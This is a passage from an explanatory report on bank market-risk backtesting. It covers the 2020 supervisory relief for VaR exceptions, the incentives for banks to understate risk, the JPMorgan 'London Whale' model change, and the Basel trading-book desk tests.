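The nine banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, about as many as the best of these models. Even GARCH models lagged because the market's behaviour changed. Between March 6 and March 28, the estimate of $\alpha$, which governs how strongly volatility responds to the latest shock, rose from 0.29 to 0.39.

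### How supervisors set the penalty aside

Supervisors in several countries decided within weeks that banks should not face the full penalty. The 1996 rule had allowed some leniency after a regime shift, but the 2020 relief was broader and took several legal forms.

| Supervisor | Relief | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Banks could keep the multiplier of December 31, 2019. Regulators later removed the exceptions of March 6 to 27 from the count | Cap until September 30, 2020 |
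| United Kingdom | Banks could offset the increase by lowering another capital charge | March 30 to September 30, 2020 |
| Euro area | The ECB lowered a different multiplier, which supervisors set | From April 16, 2020, with a review after six months |
| Switzerland | The count stayed at its level of February 1, 2020 | Until July 1, 2020, then standing practice |
| Canada | The multiplier on stressed VaR could fall from at least 3 to at least 1 | March 27, 2020 to April 30, 2021 |
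| Australia | Exceptions in the volatile period did not count | Exceptions of March and April 2020 |

The American rule already let regulators direct a bank to use a different multiplier. According to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020), the regulators offered the cap partly because they might need more time to find the causes of the exceptions. They then examined the exceptions and removed those from March 6 to 27 (16 trading days). They kept the others in the count because most came from month-end changes in valuations or from risks specific to one bank. Abboud and colleagues estimate that the initial cap saved about $3.3 billion in capital, or 9% of the market risk requirement that would otherwise have applied.

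The British and euro-area supervisors did not change the exception count but lowered other parts of banks' capital requirements. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks reduce the capital they held for risks that their VaR models did not capture (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). The European Central Bank (ECB, 2020) cut a multiplier that it normally uses to allow for banks' possible underestimation of their capital requirements.

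European legislators then created a more direct route, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020). Supervisors could exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 in individual cases if the exceptions did not result from deficiencies in the model. In its *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), the PRA told banks to apply under this article from October.

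In April, the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA (2020), froze the exception count but required banks to analyse the cause of each new exception within a month. In particular, they had to check whether exceptions continued after the model's regular recalibration. In May, FINMA (2020) decided to keep disregarding such exceptions after the freeze ended, under an existing rule that lets it do so when a bank proves that imprecision in its model was not the cause.

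Of the two big Swiss banks, only Credit Suisse benefited from the freeze. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reported that the bank had seven exceptions, which would have raised its capital requirement without the freeze. UBS had gone 250 trading days without an exception before the freeze, and it then had too few in February and March to affect its capital.

The relief from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI, 2021) was the least connected to the backtest. It applied to stressed VaR, which banks calculate with prices from a period of severe market stress, and did not depend on a bank's exceptions. PwC's *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on global market risk management* is the source for the Australian case.

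### Bad models, or one shock counted many times?

Supervisors justified the relief by saying that most of the exceptions came from the market rather than from model faults. The Basel Committee recognised in 1996 that several exceptions with a single cause are weaker evidence against a model than the same number with separate causes.

Such a string of exceptions can build up quickly even if a bank's VaR was correct the day before a shock. Suppose volatility suddenly rises fivefold and the bank's 99% VaR doesn't change. With normally distributed results, losses then exceed VaR on about 32% of days. Over the 16 trading days that the American regulators excluded, the bank would average about five exceptions, enough for the yellow zone.

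FINMA's condition is a good way to distinguish exceptions caused by the shock from those caused by a bad model. If the shock caused them, they should stop once the model includes the new data. Comparing the model with others also helps, because a fault that every available model shares is weak evidence of a problem specific to one bank.

By these standards, the banks' record from 2007 to 2009 looks bad. Their VaR rose slowly until late 2008, more than a year after the crisis began, and models built only from their own trading results did better. Market conditions explain part of the excess, since these GARCH models also had too many exceptions, but they do not explain exceptions on 10% of days. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission made a similar distinction after investigating write-downs at UBS. According to its *UBS Subprime Report* (2008), nobody could have foreseen how the mortgage crisis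 would unfold, but the bank "remains responsible for the risk assessment failures".

The shock explains much more of what happened in 2020. The exceptions were concentrated in a few weeks, and the best simple model had almost as many as the banks. Abboud and colleagues conclude that market conditions were the main cause, which seems right, although they were staff of the Federal Reserve, which had granted the relief. The comparison also favors the banks in one respect because, as Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, which would have reduced the number of exceptions. In the example above, a bank that started with a VaR 50% too high would average about four exceptions in the 16 days instead of five. Banks that started with VaR too high and still had about as many exceptions as the best benchmark may have been slower to adjust than it was. But their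 portfolios were much harder to model than a mix of three indices.

There is also direct evidence that VaR models for individual trading desks were slow to take in new information during the crash (Anderson and Mawhirter, 2020, cited by Abboud and colleagues). In the benchmark table, exception counts with daily updating and with stale inputs differ by as many as five. The shock alone seems enough to have put many well-run banks in the yellow zone, and slow updating seems to have pushed some of them further into it.

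Exceptions at different banks can share a cause even if they fall on different days. In 1998, the daily results of the six American banks were only weakly correlated, even from August to October, with most coefficients below 0.2. Over five-day periods the correlations roughly doubled. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggested that a market disruption reaches different portfolios on different days and that banks have some freedom over when they record a loss. A supervisor who sees exceptions scattered over several weeks therefore can't assume they are independent.

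The more recent exceptions at BPCE are harder to attribute to a single burst of volatility, because the three that raised its requirement in late 2025 occurred weeks apart.

### Should exceptions in a crisis count?

Critics call the penalty procyclical because it raises capital requirements when markets are already under stress. Higher volatility increases VaR, and the resulting exceptions increase the multiplier. A bank short of capital can respond by trading or lending less, which makes it harder for others to sell assets or borrow. The ECB said its relief was meant to preserve banks' ability to provide liquidity to markets, and American regulators had the same concern.

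The American formula made the problem worse by applying the multiplier to both ordinary VaR and stressed VaR, which before 2020 almost always used data from 2008. Stressed VaR already reflected crisis conditions, and the backtest did not cover it, yet each exception above the fourth could raise the capital charge on both measures.

This argument is strongest when banks have lost money and have little capital to spare. In March 2020 the largest American banks were making money on trading, although they could expect losses on loans. The multiplier also made up only 9% of the market risk requirement. Abboud and colleagues do not estimate how much less the banks would have traded if required to find the $3.3 billion, and it would be hard to do so.

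The reply is that a waiver removes the penalty in the very conditions where models fail. FINMA described the purpose of the multiplier as giving banks an incentive to correct shortcomings in their models. But 14 of the 16 exceptions in Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample came in one crisis, and almost all of those in O'Brien and Szerszen's came in another. If supervisors had excluded both crises, nearly every exception in the two studies would have disappeared. A bank that expects this treatment has little reason to pay for a model that adjusts quickly, since a slow one does perfectly well in calm markets. (Whether the penalty changes banks' behaviour in the first place is a separate matter.)

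Waiving exceptions by date also treats good and bad models alike. In the benchmark table, the best model had six exceptions and the worst had eleven, but a bank using either would have had all its exceptions from March 6 to 27 removed. UBS gained nothing from the Swiss freeze because it had so few exceptions, while Credit Suisse escaped a higher charge. The European rule is better in principle because each bank has to show that its model was not at fault. But it relies on supervisors to judge the banks' own explanations at a time when they want banks to keep lending.

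Banks' expectations of future relief matter as much as the rules. A single waiver after a pandemic need not lead banks to expect another. Switzerland went further by making its practice permanent, and some European officials wanted to do the same. The chair of the ECB's supervisory board wanted legislators to give supervisors the power to grant relief, but the Council of the European Union agreed only to temporary changes, according to Wilkes (2020) in Risk.net's *FRTB Special report 2020*. Legislators also asked the European Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether supervisors should be able to exclude such exceptions in future disturbances, according to Better Regulation.

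Supervisors could keep more of the incentive by postponing the penalty instead of cancelling it. A bank would then know that its March exceptions would raise its multiplier a year later, when capital is easier to find. Supervisors could also excuse only as many exceptions as a good benchmark model had over the same days. In the Federal Reserve example, they would excuse six, so a bank with eleven exceptions would be left with five and a multiplier of 3.40. But the benchmark has to resemble the bank's own portfolio, and a bank with unusual positions could always argue that it does not.

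## Does the capital penalty stop banks from understating their risk?

A bank that understates its VaR needs less capital at first, but it will have more exceptions, which can raise its multiplier. The penalty deters understatement only if the higher multiplier costs the bank at least as much as the low VaR saves.

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. If it reports this figure and stays in the green zone, it must hold $300 million in capital. Accurate models sometimes land in the yellow zone by chance, so an honest bank would hold about $305 million on average. The table shows what happens if the bank always reports the same fraction of its true one-day and ten-day VaR. It assumes that daily results are independent and normally distributed and that the supervisor always applies the standard increments.

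| Reported VaR (true VaR is 100) | Average exceptions a year | Chance of staying green | Average multiplier | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 89% | 3.05 | 305 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 52% | 3.26 | 294 |
| 85 | 6.0 | 28% | 3.45 | 294 |
| 75 | 10.1 | 2% | 3.85 | 289 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 0% | 4.00 | 200 |

A small understatement gains a bank very little. A bank that reports a VaR of 85 instead of 100, a 15% understatement, lowers its average capital requirement by less than 4%. The Basel Committee intended this when it set the increments to the capital multiplier.

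The penalty fails to stop large understatements because the multiplier cannot exceed four. Suppose a bank's true VaR is 100, so that accurate reporting would require 300 in capital at the base multiplier of three. If the bank reports less than 75, it holds less than 300 even in the red zone. If it reports 50, it holds at most 200, whether it has ten exceptions or thirty.

Fat tails also weaken the penalty for small understatements. If losses follow Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bank that reports a VaR of 85 when the true figure is 100 averages about four exceptions a year and stays in the green zone in 60% of years. Its capital then averages about 273, so understating saves it 32, compared with 11 when losses are normally distributed.

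The multiplier therefore can't deter a bank from halving its reported VaR. The supervisor has to do that by threatening to withdraw approval of the model and move the bank to the standardised approach. The strength of this threat depends on how much capital that approach would require. If it would require 600, losing approval would be very expensive. If it would require 320, the bank risks little by reporting 50. Ewerhart (2002) argues in *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection* that supervisors have limited power to penalise banks partly because simpler rules exist alongside the models. If the penalty made a model require more capital than the standardised approach, the bank could switch.

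### Saving now and paying later

The averages in the table leave out timing. A bank that starts reporting a VaR of 85 holds 255 in capital until it has had five exceptions, which takes about ten months on average. It saves capital immediately and may never incur the penalty.

This matters most when capital is temporarily scarce. Suppose the bank reports 50 for one quarter and then returns to honest reporting. It holds 150 less capital during that quarter and has about eight exceptions. The exceptions raise its multiplier to 3.75 for the next four quarters, so it holds an extra 75 in each. This example ignores the sixty-day averaging of VaR and any later exceptions. If the cost of capital is constant, the bank loses, because holding the extra 75 for four quarters costs twice as much as it saved by holding 150 less for one. But if capital costs more than twice as much during the first quarter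 as it does later, the bank gains.

The first draft of *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014), gives late 2008 as an example. A bank whose true VaR had jumped could report the increase and raise capital during the financial crisis. Or it could understate its VaR, accept some exceptions and raise the capital in mid-2009, when investors might be more willing to provide it.

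The multiplier also discourages a bank from correcting an understated VaR. A bank in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4, holds 200 in capital if it keeps reporting a VaR of 50. If it starts reporting 100, it holds 400 until enough of the old exceptions drop out of the count to lower the multiplier.

### Why two formal models reach different conclusions

Economists have modelled this choice and reached apparently conflicting results. Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, concluded that banks have an incentive to understate their risk and that much stricter penalties would be needed to prevent it. The working-paper version, *Testing backtesting* (1998), models a bank that chooses how cautious a risk model to use under a simplified Basel rule. The bank dislikes required capital because it could use the money elsewhere.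 Lucas also tried different planning horizons, attitudes to risk and distributions of returns.

Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, found instead that the rules "can be very effective" at getting banks to reveal their risk. The bank in their model chooses both its investments and the VaR it reports. It is averse to risk, but it has insured deposits and limited liability, so part of any very large loss falls on others. It trades continuously in markets where prices don't jump, and the supervisor can't observe its positions.

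Two details in the 2004 draft of Cuoco and Liu's paper reduce the disagreement. First, the bank in the model faces a cash sanction as well as the multiplier. The sanction is 1% of the amount by which a loss exceeds reported VaR, or $100,000 on a loss $10 million above VaR. It represents damage to the bank's reputation and other action by the supervisor. Second, Cuoco and Liu note that the bank would report a VaR of zero without the sanction.

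They also use a loose standard of honesty. They found that, for all but the least risk-averse banks, the sanction keeps reported VaR from falling below the true 90% VaR. With normally distributed results, the 90% VaR is only 55% of the 99% VaR that the bank is supposed to report.

Their numerical results show where the incentive fails. They count exceptions over fixed years and assume that the bank's current multiplier is three. The table gives the VaR that a bank with low risk aversion reports on the last day of the year, as a share of its true 99% VaR.

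| Exceptions so far | Reported share of true VaR | Effect of one more exception on next year's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | None |
| 5 | 100% | Rises from 3.40 to 3.50 |
| 10 | 58% | None |

In Cuoco and Liu's model, the bank reports its true VaR when another exception would increase its capital penalty and understates it otherwise. The real rule counts exceptions over a rolling window instead of the model's fixed years, but a bank with ten exceptions still has little to lose from an eleventh. In all the cases that Cuoco and Liu tabulate, a bank with twice the risk aversion reports between 100% and 110% of its true VaR.

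Both models therefore imply that the multiplier is too weak by itself. They differ mainly on whether banks face enough other pressure to make up for this weakness. In calm years banks have reported too much risk, which suggests that many face such pressure. Ewerhart's explanation is that supervisors can't tell prudent banks from reckless ones and so have to restrict them all, which leads prudent banks to be more cautious than necessary.

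Danielsson and Zhou (2017) concluded in *Why risk is so hard to measure* that banks can easily understate VaR on purpose without violating regulations.

### Do banks short of capital have more exceptions?

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines whether 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe understated their risk. It uses 497 quarterly observations from the banks' filings for 2002 to 2013, each giving one bank's 99% VaR and exception count.

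Researchers cannot observe a bank's true VaR, so they infer understatement from later exceptions. A bank that loses capital may take more risk or less, and its reported VaR should change accordingly. But if the reported VaR is accurate, losses should still exceed it on 1% of days. If exceptions become more common after a bank's capital falls, its reported VaR was too low for the risk it was taking.

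They estimated this relationship with a regression:

$$\text{Exceptions}_{i,t+1} = \beta \,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{Equity}}{\text{Assets}}\right)_{i,t} + \lambda_i + \delta_t + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

Bank *i*'s equity ratio is measured at the start of a quarter, and its exceptions are counted over the quarter that follows. $\lambda_i$ removes lasting differences between banks, such as modelling skill, and $\delta_t$ removes shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. The controls include the bank's size and profitability.

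When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. An accurate model averages about 0.63 a quarter, and the banks in the sample averaged 0.54. Begley and colleagues estimate that the increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. A rough check, which assumes normally distributed results and a rise from 0.63 to 1.80 exceptions a quarter, gives about 18%.

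They say this saves the bank a fifth of its market risk capital, but that saving lasts only until the multiplier rises. Under the assumptions of the first table, a bank that always reported 80 would save about 4% on average, so most of the gain comes from the delay, as their own theory implies. The amounts were modest for most banks. In 2008 the VaR-based charge averaged about $1.7 billion, or 4.1% of tier 1 capital (the core capital that regulators count), so a fifth of it was less than 1% of tier 1 capital. At the bank with the largest charge relative to its capital, a fifth of the charge was 2.7% of tier 1 capital.

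The link between lower equity and more exceptions was stronger where banks would have gained more from understating VaR. These were banks with large trading businesses and banks whose share price had fallen by at least 5% in a quarter, which makes new capital harder to raise. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

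### Bad faith or a bad model?

The main rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis. Their models would have failed just as their capital fell, even if no bank understated VaR to lower its capital requirement. Controlling for each bank and each quarter separately doesn't rule this out, because the problem would affect only certain banks in certain quarters.

Begley and colleagues tried several ways to rule it out. They dropped 2007 to give banks time to update their models after the first shock. They controlled for each bank's earlier exceptions, as a sign of a poor model, and for its exposure to mortgage securities. The relationship held in each test. When they examined each bank separately, it had the expected direction at 70% of them, so it didn't come from one or two disastrous cases.

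However, dropping 2007 is less convincing than it sounds, because the slow rise in VaR that O'Brien and Szerszen found lasted until late 2008. Many models were probably still out of date when the test resumes. When Begley and colleagues left out the whole crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in the full regression. That fits their theory, since capital is most expensive in a crisis, but bad models would produce the same result.

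One test groups banks by their number of exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to end the next quarter in the green zone, while one with four to eight could expect to be in the yellow zone. Model quality should be similar on either side of the boundary, but the incentives differ. Banks that expect to be in the green zone want to avoid the yellow zone's extra scrutiny and higher multiplier, while those that expect to be in the yellow zone already anticipate both.

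In the next quarter, banks in the green zone averaged 0.28 exceptions and those in the yellow zone averaged 2.38. When Begley and colleagues compared only banks with two to seven earlier exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. They found no similar jump at other cutoffs. Low equity also seemed to matter more in the yellow zone.

This is suggestive, but the yellow group contains only 24 bank-quarters. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank with six in the past nine months is likely to have more in the next three even if it reports its risk honestly. The incentive for caution also varies within the green zone. A bank with no recent exceptions can have four without any penalty, so it has less reason for caution than a bank with three.

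They also found that when a bank had less equity, its reported VaR responded less to the past year's stock market volatility, which suggests a possible way of understating risk. Managers may have chosen volatility assumptions that kept VaR low, or they may have put off an update that would have raised it. A bank short of capital has a reason to postpone such an update and can do so without falsifying anything. The exception data can't distinguish such a delay from deliberate manipulation.

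There is good evidence that VaR was too low at weakly capitalised banks during the crisis, but weaker evidence that the banks intended this. If Begley and colleagues are right about the motive, penalties should be tougher when capital is scarce. In 2020 supervisors eased penalties instead. Begley and colleagues suggest tying the penalty to the cost of capital and comparing each bank's exceptions with the average at other banks.

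### How JPMorgan halved a VaR figure

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One of its traders became known as the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Its analysts had decided that the existing model overstated risk, and in late January the office hurriedly adopted a new one. The bank should have obtained approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, but didn't. Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) excerpts these findings from a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

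The new model halved the portfolio's VaR overnight, according to the summary of the Senate report in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The traders could then add to their positions without breaching the VaR limit. Other warnings remained, and by April 17 the office had exceeded another risk limit for 71 days, by 1,074%.

A risk committee at the bank had approved the model. According to the magazine CFO, JPMorgan's task force later found that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets, a process that an internal review called "error prone". In May the bank went back to the old model, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank now considered the new one "inadequate" (Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle Don't Blame VaR Just Yet*). By April 2013 the bank had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio in 15 months, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan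 Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

The case is poor evidence that banks understate VaR to save regulatory capital. The immediate pressure came from the bank's internal limits, and some of the error seems to have been carelessness. The analysts' complaint about the old model also had some basis, since banks had often overstated VaR in calm years. But the case shows how easily a bank could halve a VaR figure, and that requiring a supervisor's approval gives little protection if the bank doesn't ask for it.

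A bank-wide count of exceptions could hardly have exposed the problem in time. Suppose one portfolio has a true VaR of 60, the rest of the bank has a true VaR of 100, and their results are independent and normally distributed. The bank's true VaR is then about 117. If a faulty model halves the portfolio's VaR to 30, the bank reports a total of 104, only about 10% too low. It would average between four and five exceptions a year and stay in the green zone about half the time. JPMorgan used its new model for only about 70 trading days. Over that period, the hypothetical bank would average 1.3 exceptions, compared with 0.7 under an accurate model.

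A backtest of the portfolio alone would have been far more powerful. With VaR at half its true level, the portfolio would average more than eight exceptions in 70 days. The current Basel rules do test individual trading desks. But even a test at that level counts only the losses that traders record, and the Senate report also found that the traders had valued their positions too favourably, which hid some of the losses.

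## How did the post-crisis trading-book rules change the test, and where are they in force?

In July 2009 the Basel Committee responded to the financial crisis by adding stressed VaR to the capital formula. To calculate it, a bank applies the price moves from a year of severe stress, such as 2008, to its current portfolio. Banks had to hold capital against both ordinary and stressed VaR, each multiplied by at least three.

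Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a one-day VaR of $10 million based on recent prices and $25 million based on 2008 prices. Its capital requirement rises from $94.9 million to $332 million. A fifth exception now adds $44 million instead of $12.6 million, because the plus factor applies to both VaR figures.

The Committee then replaced the whole formula through its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (the trading book is the set of positions a bank holds to trade). It published the new standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level replaces both VaR figures, and supervisors approve models one trading desk at a time.

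### Expected shortfall sets the capital, but banks still backtest VaR

Replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference when losses are normally distributed. The gap between the two measures widens when the tails are fatter. If losses follow Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR.

The test is still a count of exceptions to one-day 99% VaR. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a day with a missing VaR figure or trading result also counts as an exception, so a computer failure cannot remove a bank's worst days from the count.

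The Basel Committee does not explain in its guidance why it kept VaR for the backtest, but there are good reasons. The expected shortfall in the capital formula uses prices from a period of stress and assumes that some positions would take months to sell, so it does not forecast the next day's results. Comparing it with results over such long periods would fail for the same reason as backtesting ten-day VaR. To backtest expected shortfall, a bank would need to calculate a separate one-day version from recent prices.

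When the Committee was drafting the rules, statisticians also still disagreed about whether expected shortfall could be backtested. An exception count, by contrast, was familiar and works the same way at every bank.

A bank can pass the test even if its expected shortfall is wrong. Suppose a desk's model assumes normally distributed losses and gets VaR exactly right at both 97.5% and 99%, but losses beyond the 99% VaR are on average three times as large as the model predicts. The desk will have the right number of exceptions, but its expected shortfall will be only 52% of the true figure. Trading results also cannot show that a bank has picked too mild a stress period and therefore holds too little capital.

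### The penalties are the same size as before

The basic multiplier fell from 3 to 1.5 because it now applies to a figure that already reflects stressed markets. The increases for exceptions also fell by almost exactly half.

| Exceptions in 250 days | 1996 multiplier | Increase | Current multiplier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 3.00 | none | 1.50 | none |
| 5 (amber) | 3.40 | 13.3% | 1.70 | 13.3% |
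| 6 | 3.50 | 16.7% | 1.76 | 17.3% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 21.7% | 1.83 | 22.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 25.0% | 1.88 | 25.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 28.3% | 1.92 | 28.0% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 33.3% |

The largest difference is less than one percentage point. A bank that greatly understates its risk therefore still saves capital, even at the maximum multiplier. The multiplier also does not apply to some parts of the new requirement, such as the charge for risks with too little price data, so the same number of exceptions can raise a bank's total market risk capital by less than the table suggests.

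### A separate test for every desk

Under the old rules, supervisors who lost confidence in a model had few options between raising the multiplier and withdrawing approval. They can now remove a single desk from the model. The bank must then calculate capital for all of that desk's positions with the standardised approach.

Each desk backtests its one-day VaR at both 99% and 97.5%. A desk can no longer use its internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in twelve months. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%, so both limits allow 4.8 times the expected number.

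These limits are very loose. The last column below comes from the Basel Committee's own error table, and the second assumes normally distributed results.

| True coverage of the desk's 99% VaR | VaR too low by | Average exceptions a year | Chance of passing the 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 2.5 | almost 100% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 99.8% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 96.0% |
| 96% | 25% | 10 | 79.5% |
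| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 51.8% |

A desk that has exceptions three times as often as it should passes in 96% of years, and one that has them five times as often passes in about half. The 97.5% limit adds little, because a desk whose VaR is 29% too low at both levels has about a 2% chance of exceeding that limit.

The Committee had some reason to be lenient, because exceptions cluster and a desk that fails can no longer use its model at all. A stricter limit would catch more poor models. If desks failed at ten exceptions, and exceptions were independent, the pass rate would fall from 96% to 78% for a desk with 97% coverage, and from 52% to 20% for one with 95%. A bank with fifty accurate desks would have one wrongly fail only about every 80 years. If exceptions always came in pairs, however, one would wrongly fail about every two years, compared with about every 70 years at the actual limit.

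The desk test is much better at catching gross understatement of VaR, which the multiplier fails to deter. A desk that reports half its true VaR will almost certainly lose permission to use its model, though this can take a while. JPMorgan used its faulty model for about 70 trading days, and a desk reporting half its true VaR has only an 8% chance of recording more than 12 exceptions in that time.

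The rules also make some exceptions more likely. Desks must calculate the VaR for this test from the last twelve months of data, weighting each day equally. They may not choose to rescale past price moves in a way that shortens this period, but they may scale volatility up to reflect a recent period of stress if they notify the supervisor in advance. Equal weighting gives VaR some of the same slowness that O'Brien and Szerszen found in banks' models during the financial crisis, but it also prevents banks from shortening the history to lower VaR.

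The Committee also extended its 1996 allowance for regime shifts to individual desks, so supervisors may let a desk keep its models while it adapts to a crisis.

### Checking whether the model prices the desk's positions correctly

A desk must also pass the profit and loss attribution test. Risk models are usually simpler than the models traders use to value their positions, and this test addresses that problem, which the exception count handles badly.

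Suppose a desk owns $100 million of one company's bonds and loses $0.5 million for each rise of 0.1 percentage points in their yield. The traders' system uses the bonds' own yield, while the risk model uses a government bond yield plus the average extra yield on similar companies' bonds. If the government yield and the average extra yield each rise by 0.1 points in a day, but this company's extra yield rises by 0.3, the traders' system shows a loss of $2 million and the risk model a loss of $1 million.

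The $2 million is the hypothetical result, which the bank also uses in the backtest. The $1 million is the risk-theoretical result, which is the risk model's estimate of how the day's price moves changed the value of the previous evening's positions. The bank calculates both every day and compares the latest 250 pairs in two ways.

It first ranks each set of results from the worst day to the best and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks, known as the Spearman correlation:

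$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R_{\text{risk}},\,R_{\text{hyp}})}{\sigma_{R_{\text{risk}}}\,\sigma_{R_{\text{hyp}}}}$$

A value of 1 means that both systems put the days in the same order. The bank then calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the spread of results without regard to dates. For any amount *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of days with a result of *x* or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

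$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{risk}}(x) - F_{\text{hyp}}(x)\right|$$

If 30% of the traders' results but only 20% of the risk model's are losses of at least $1 million, *D* is at least 0.10. The two statistics together determine the desk's zone.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Largest gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Desk keeps its model |
| Amber | all other results | | Desk keeps its model with a capital surcharge |
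| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Desk moves to the standardised approach |

A desk in the red zone can use its model again only when it reaches the green zone and has met the exception limits over the previous twelve months. The surcharge for amber desks grows with their share of the approved desks' capital requirement under the standardised approach. Suppose the approved desks would need $1,000 million of capital under the standardised approach but $600 million under the model, and amber desks account for a quarter of the $1,000 million. The surcharge rate is half of that 25% share, or 12.5%, and applying it to the $400 million difference gives $50 million.

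The correlation cannot detect a model that misstates every result by the same proportion. If the risk model's results are all half the traders' figures, the days rank in the same order and the correlation is a perfect 1. The distributions are still very different. With normally distributed results, the underlying gap between them is about 0.16, so the desk almost always lands in the red zone. If every result is only a fifth too small, the underlying gap is about 0.05 and the desk would usually stay green. VaR based on the same model would also be about a fifth too low, and the desk would pass the 99% exception limit in about 96% of years. A desk with an error of that size could therefore pass both tests for years.

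The attribution test uses all 250 days, not just the handful with exceptions, to find missing risk factors and bad pricing formulas. It does not check forecasts, because both systems start from price moves that have already happened and calculate their effect on the portfolio. The backtest is needed alongside it because a model can value every position correctly and still predict too few large market moves. For example, if a bank's price history comes from an unusually calm year, its VaR may be far too low even though its two systems agree perfectly about each day's result.

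An earlier version of the test had no amber zone. Risk.net's *Basel to scrap automatic fails for P&L test* reported banks' complaints that it was too hard to pass and would force many desks to stop using their models. The complaint still has some merit, because the test can penalise good hedging. Suppose a risk model omits a risk that moves a desk's results by $1 million on a typical day. If the risks it includes move them by $10 million, the correlation is above 0.99. If the desk hedges those risks down to $1 million, the correlation falls to about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone even though it is much safer and its model is no worse. A supervisor could answer that the omitted risk now accounts for half the variance, so the model describes this desk badly.

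The Basel Committee removed one source of unfair failures. If the traders' system and the risk model use different data providers or record prices at different times of day, the bank can use the traders' data for the risk model's side of the comparison. It must document the change and justify it to the supervisor, and it can't alter the traders' side to match the risk model.

### Losses from prices that rarely trade

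Some risks have too little price data to model. Under the Basel standard, a bank can include a risk factor in its expected shortfall model if the factor has at least 100 real prices from the past year, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. All other factors are "non-modellable", and the bank holds separate capital against each one based on a stress scenario.

A loss from such a factor can cause an exception even though the bank already holds capital for it. The supervisor can let the bank disregard the exception, but only if the separate charge is larger than the whole loss. In the Basel Committee's example, a desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million. A charge of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million excess over VaR, but the exception still counts because the charge is less than €1.5 million. The bank must also show that the factor caused the loss and document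 the factor's past movements.

This is stricter than waiving exceptions by date, as some supervisors did in 2020, because the bank must identify a cause and show that its capital would have covered the loss.

### Why banks might not want a model

Banks can choose which desks to put forward, but the general provisions chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* forbids them to leave a desk out because the standardised approach would require less capital. A desk that the bank leaves out must wait at least a year before it can qualify. Approved desks must also account for at least 10% of the bank's market risk requirement, or the bank can't use models at all. A bank with only one or two approved desks could therefore lose the use of models entirely if one desk fails.

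The chapter also weakens the safeguard that Robert Gumerlock cited in 1996 against banks keeping two models. The Basel Committee now says that a bank's regulatory model and the one it uses internally are "likely to differ", though they must share a core design and cover the same risk factors.

Approval to use internal models therefore brings a lot of work, including quarterly tests of every desk, price data for every risk factor and a yearly validation by staff who did not build the model. The bank must also calculate standardised capital, and the Basel output floor limits its capital saving because total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure. Interest has been low in Britain, and Pithia and Lagan report in *FRTB regulation* that the PRA proposed several changes partly to encourage banks to use internal models.

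If few banks apply to use internal models, the desk tests will constrain few banks. A supervisor who distrusts models may not mind, but the standardised approach has its own errors, and because it is a fixed formula, it produces no forecast to backtest.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The Committee set January 2023 as the start date for its standard, but the standard binds a bank only once the bank's own country adopts it. Canada and Japan have applied the new market risk rules since 2024 and Switzerland since January 2025. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, where many of the largest trading banks are based, all delayed them. The exceptions at BPCE and Barclays in 2025 therefore counted under the older VaR rules.

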